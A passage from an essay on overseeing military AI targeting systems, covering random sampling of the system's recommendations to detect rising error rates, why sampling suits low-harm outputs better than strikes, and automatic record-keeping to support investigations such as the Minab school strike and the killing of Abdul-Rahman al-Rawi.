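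Reviewers can also examine a random sample, such as 50 of the day's 1,000 recommendations. At 30 minutes each, that takes 25 hours of work, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000. If the system is normally wrong 5 percent of the time, reviewers should find two or three errors in the 50. The commander could order her staff to stop relying on the system whenever reviewers find six or more. If the true error rate jumped to 15 percent, perhaps because the enemy had changed his camouflage, reviewers using this rule would catch the change on the first day about 78 percent of the time. At the normal error rate, they would raise a false alarm about one day in 26.

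But checking a sample of recommendations does more to protect the force's later decisions than to protect the people being bombed now. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the reviewers would on average stop two or three of them and let the rest through. This estimate also assumes that the reviewers recognise every error they examine, so they need better evidence than the system had. Sampling therefore suits outputs that do little harm when they are wrong, such as a warning that tells soldiers to take cover, much better than it suits strikes on buildings.

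### Explaining afterwards

Keeping records takes almost no time during the fight, because software can do it automatically. Besides the model, its data and what the officer saw, a useful record would include the age of each item of data, how long she looked at the screen, and any explanation she asked for. An investigator could then tell whether she had failed to read a warning, had too little time to read it, or never received one. In the Minab case, these facts would distinguish the effect of old data from the effects of haste and opacity.

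Marijan wants records that support independent review as well as internal use. She describes the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. An investigation by Airwars and *The Independent* identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in which officials acknowledged using AI to help with targeting. Outside investigators such as Airwars can identify a victim, but only the military can show what its software recommended and what its officers did with the recommendation.

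An army that relies on records cannot prevent the first mistake, and it depends on leaders who want to know what happened. More than 120 days after the Minab strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final account, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard review of the intelligence.
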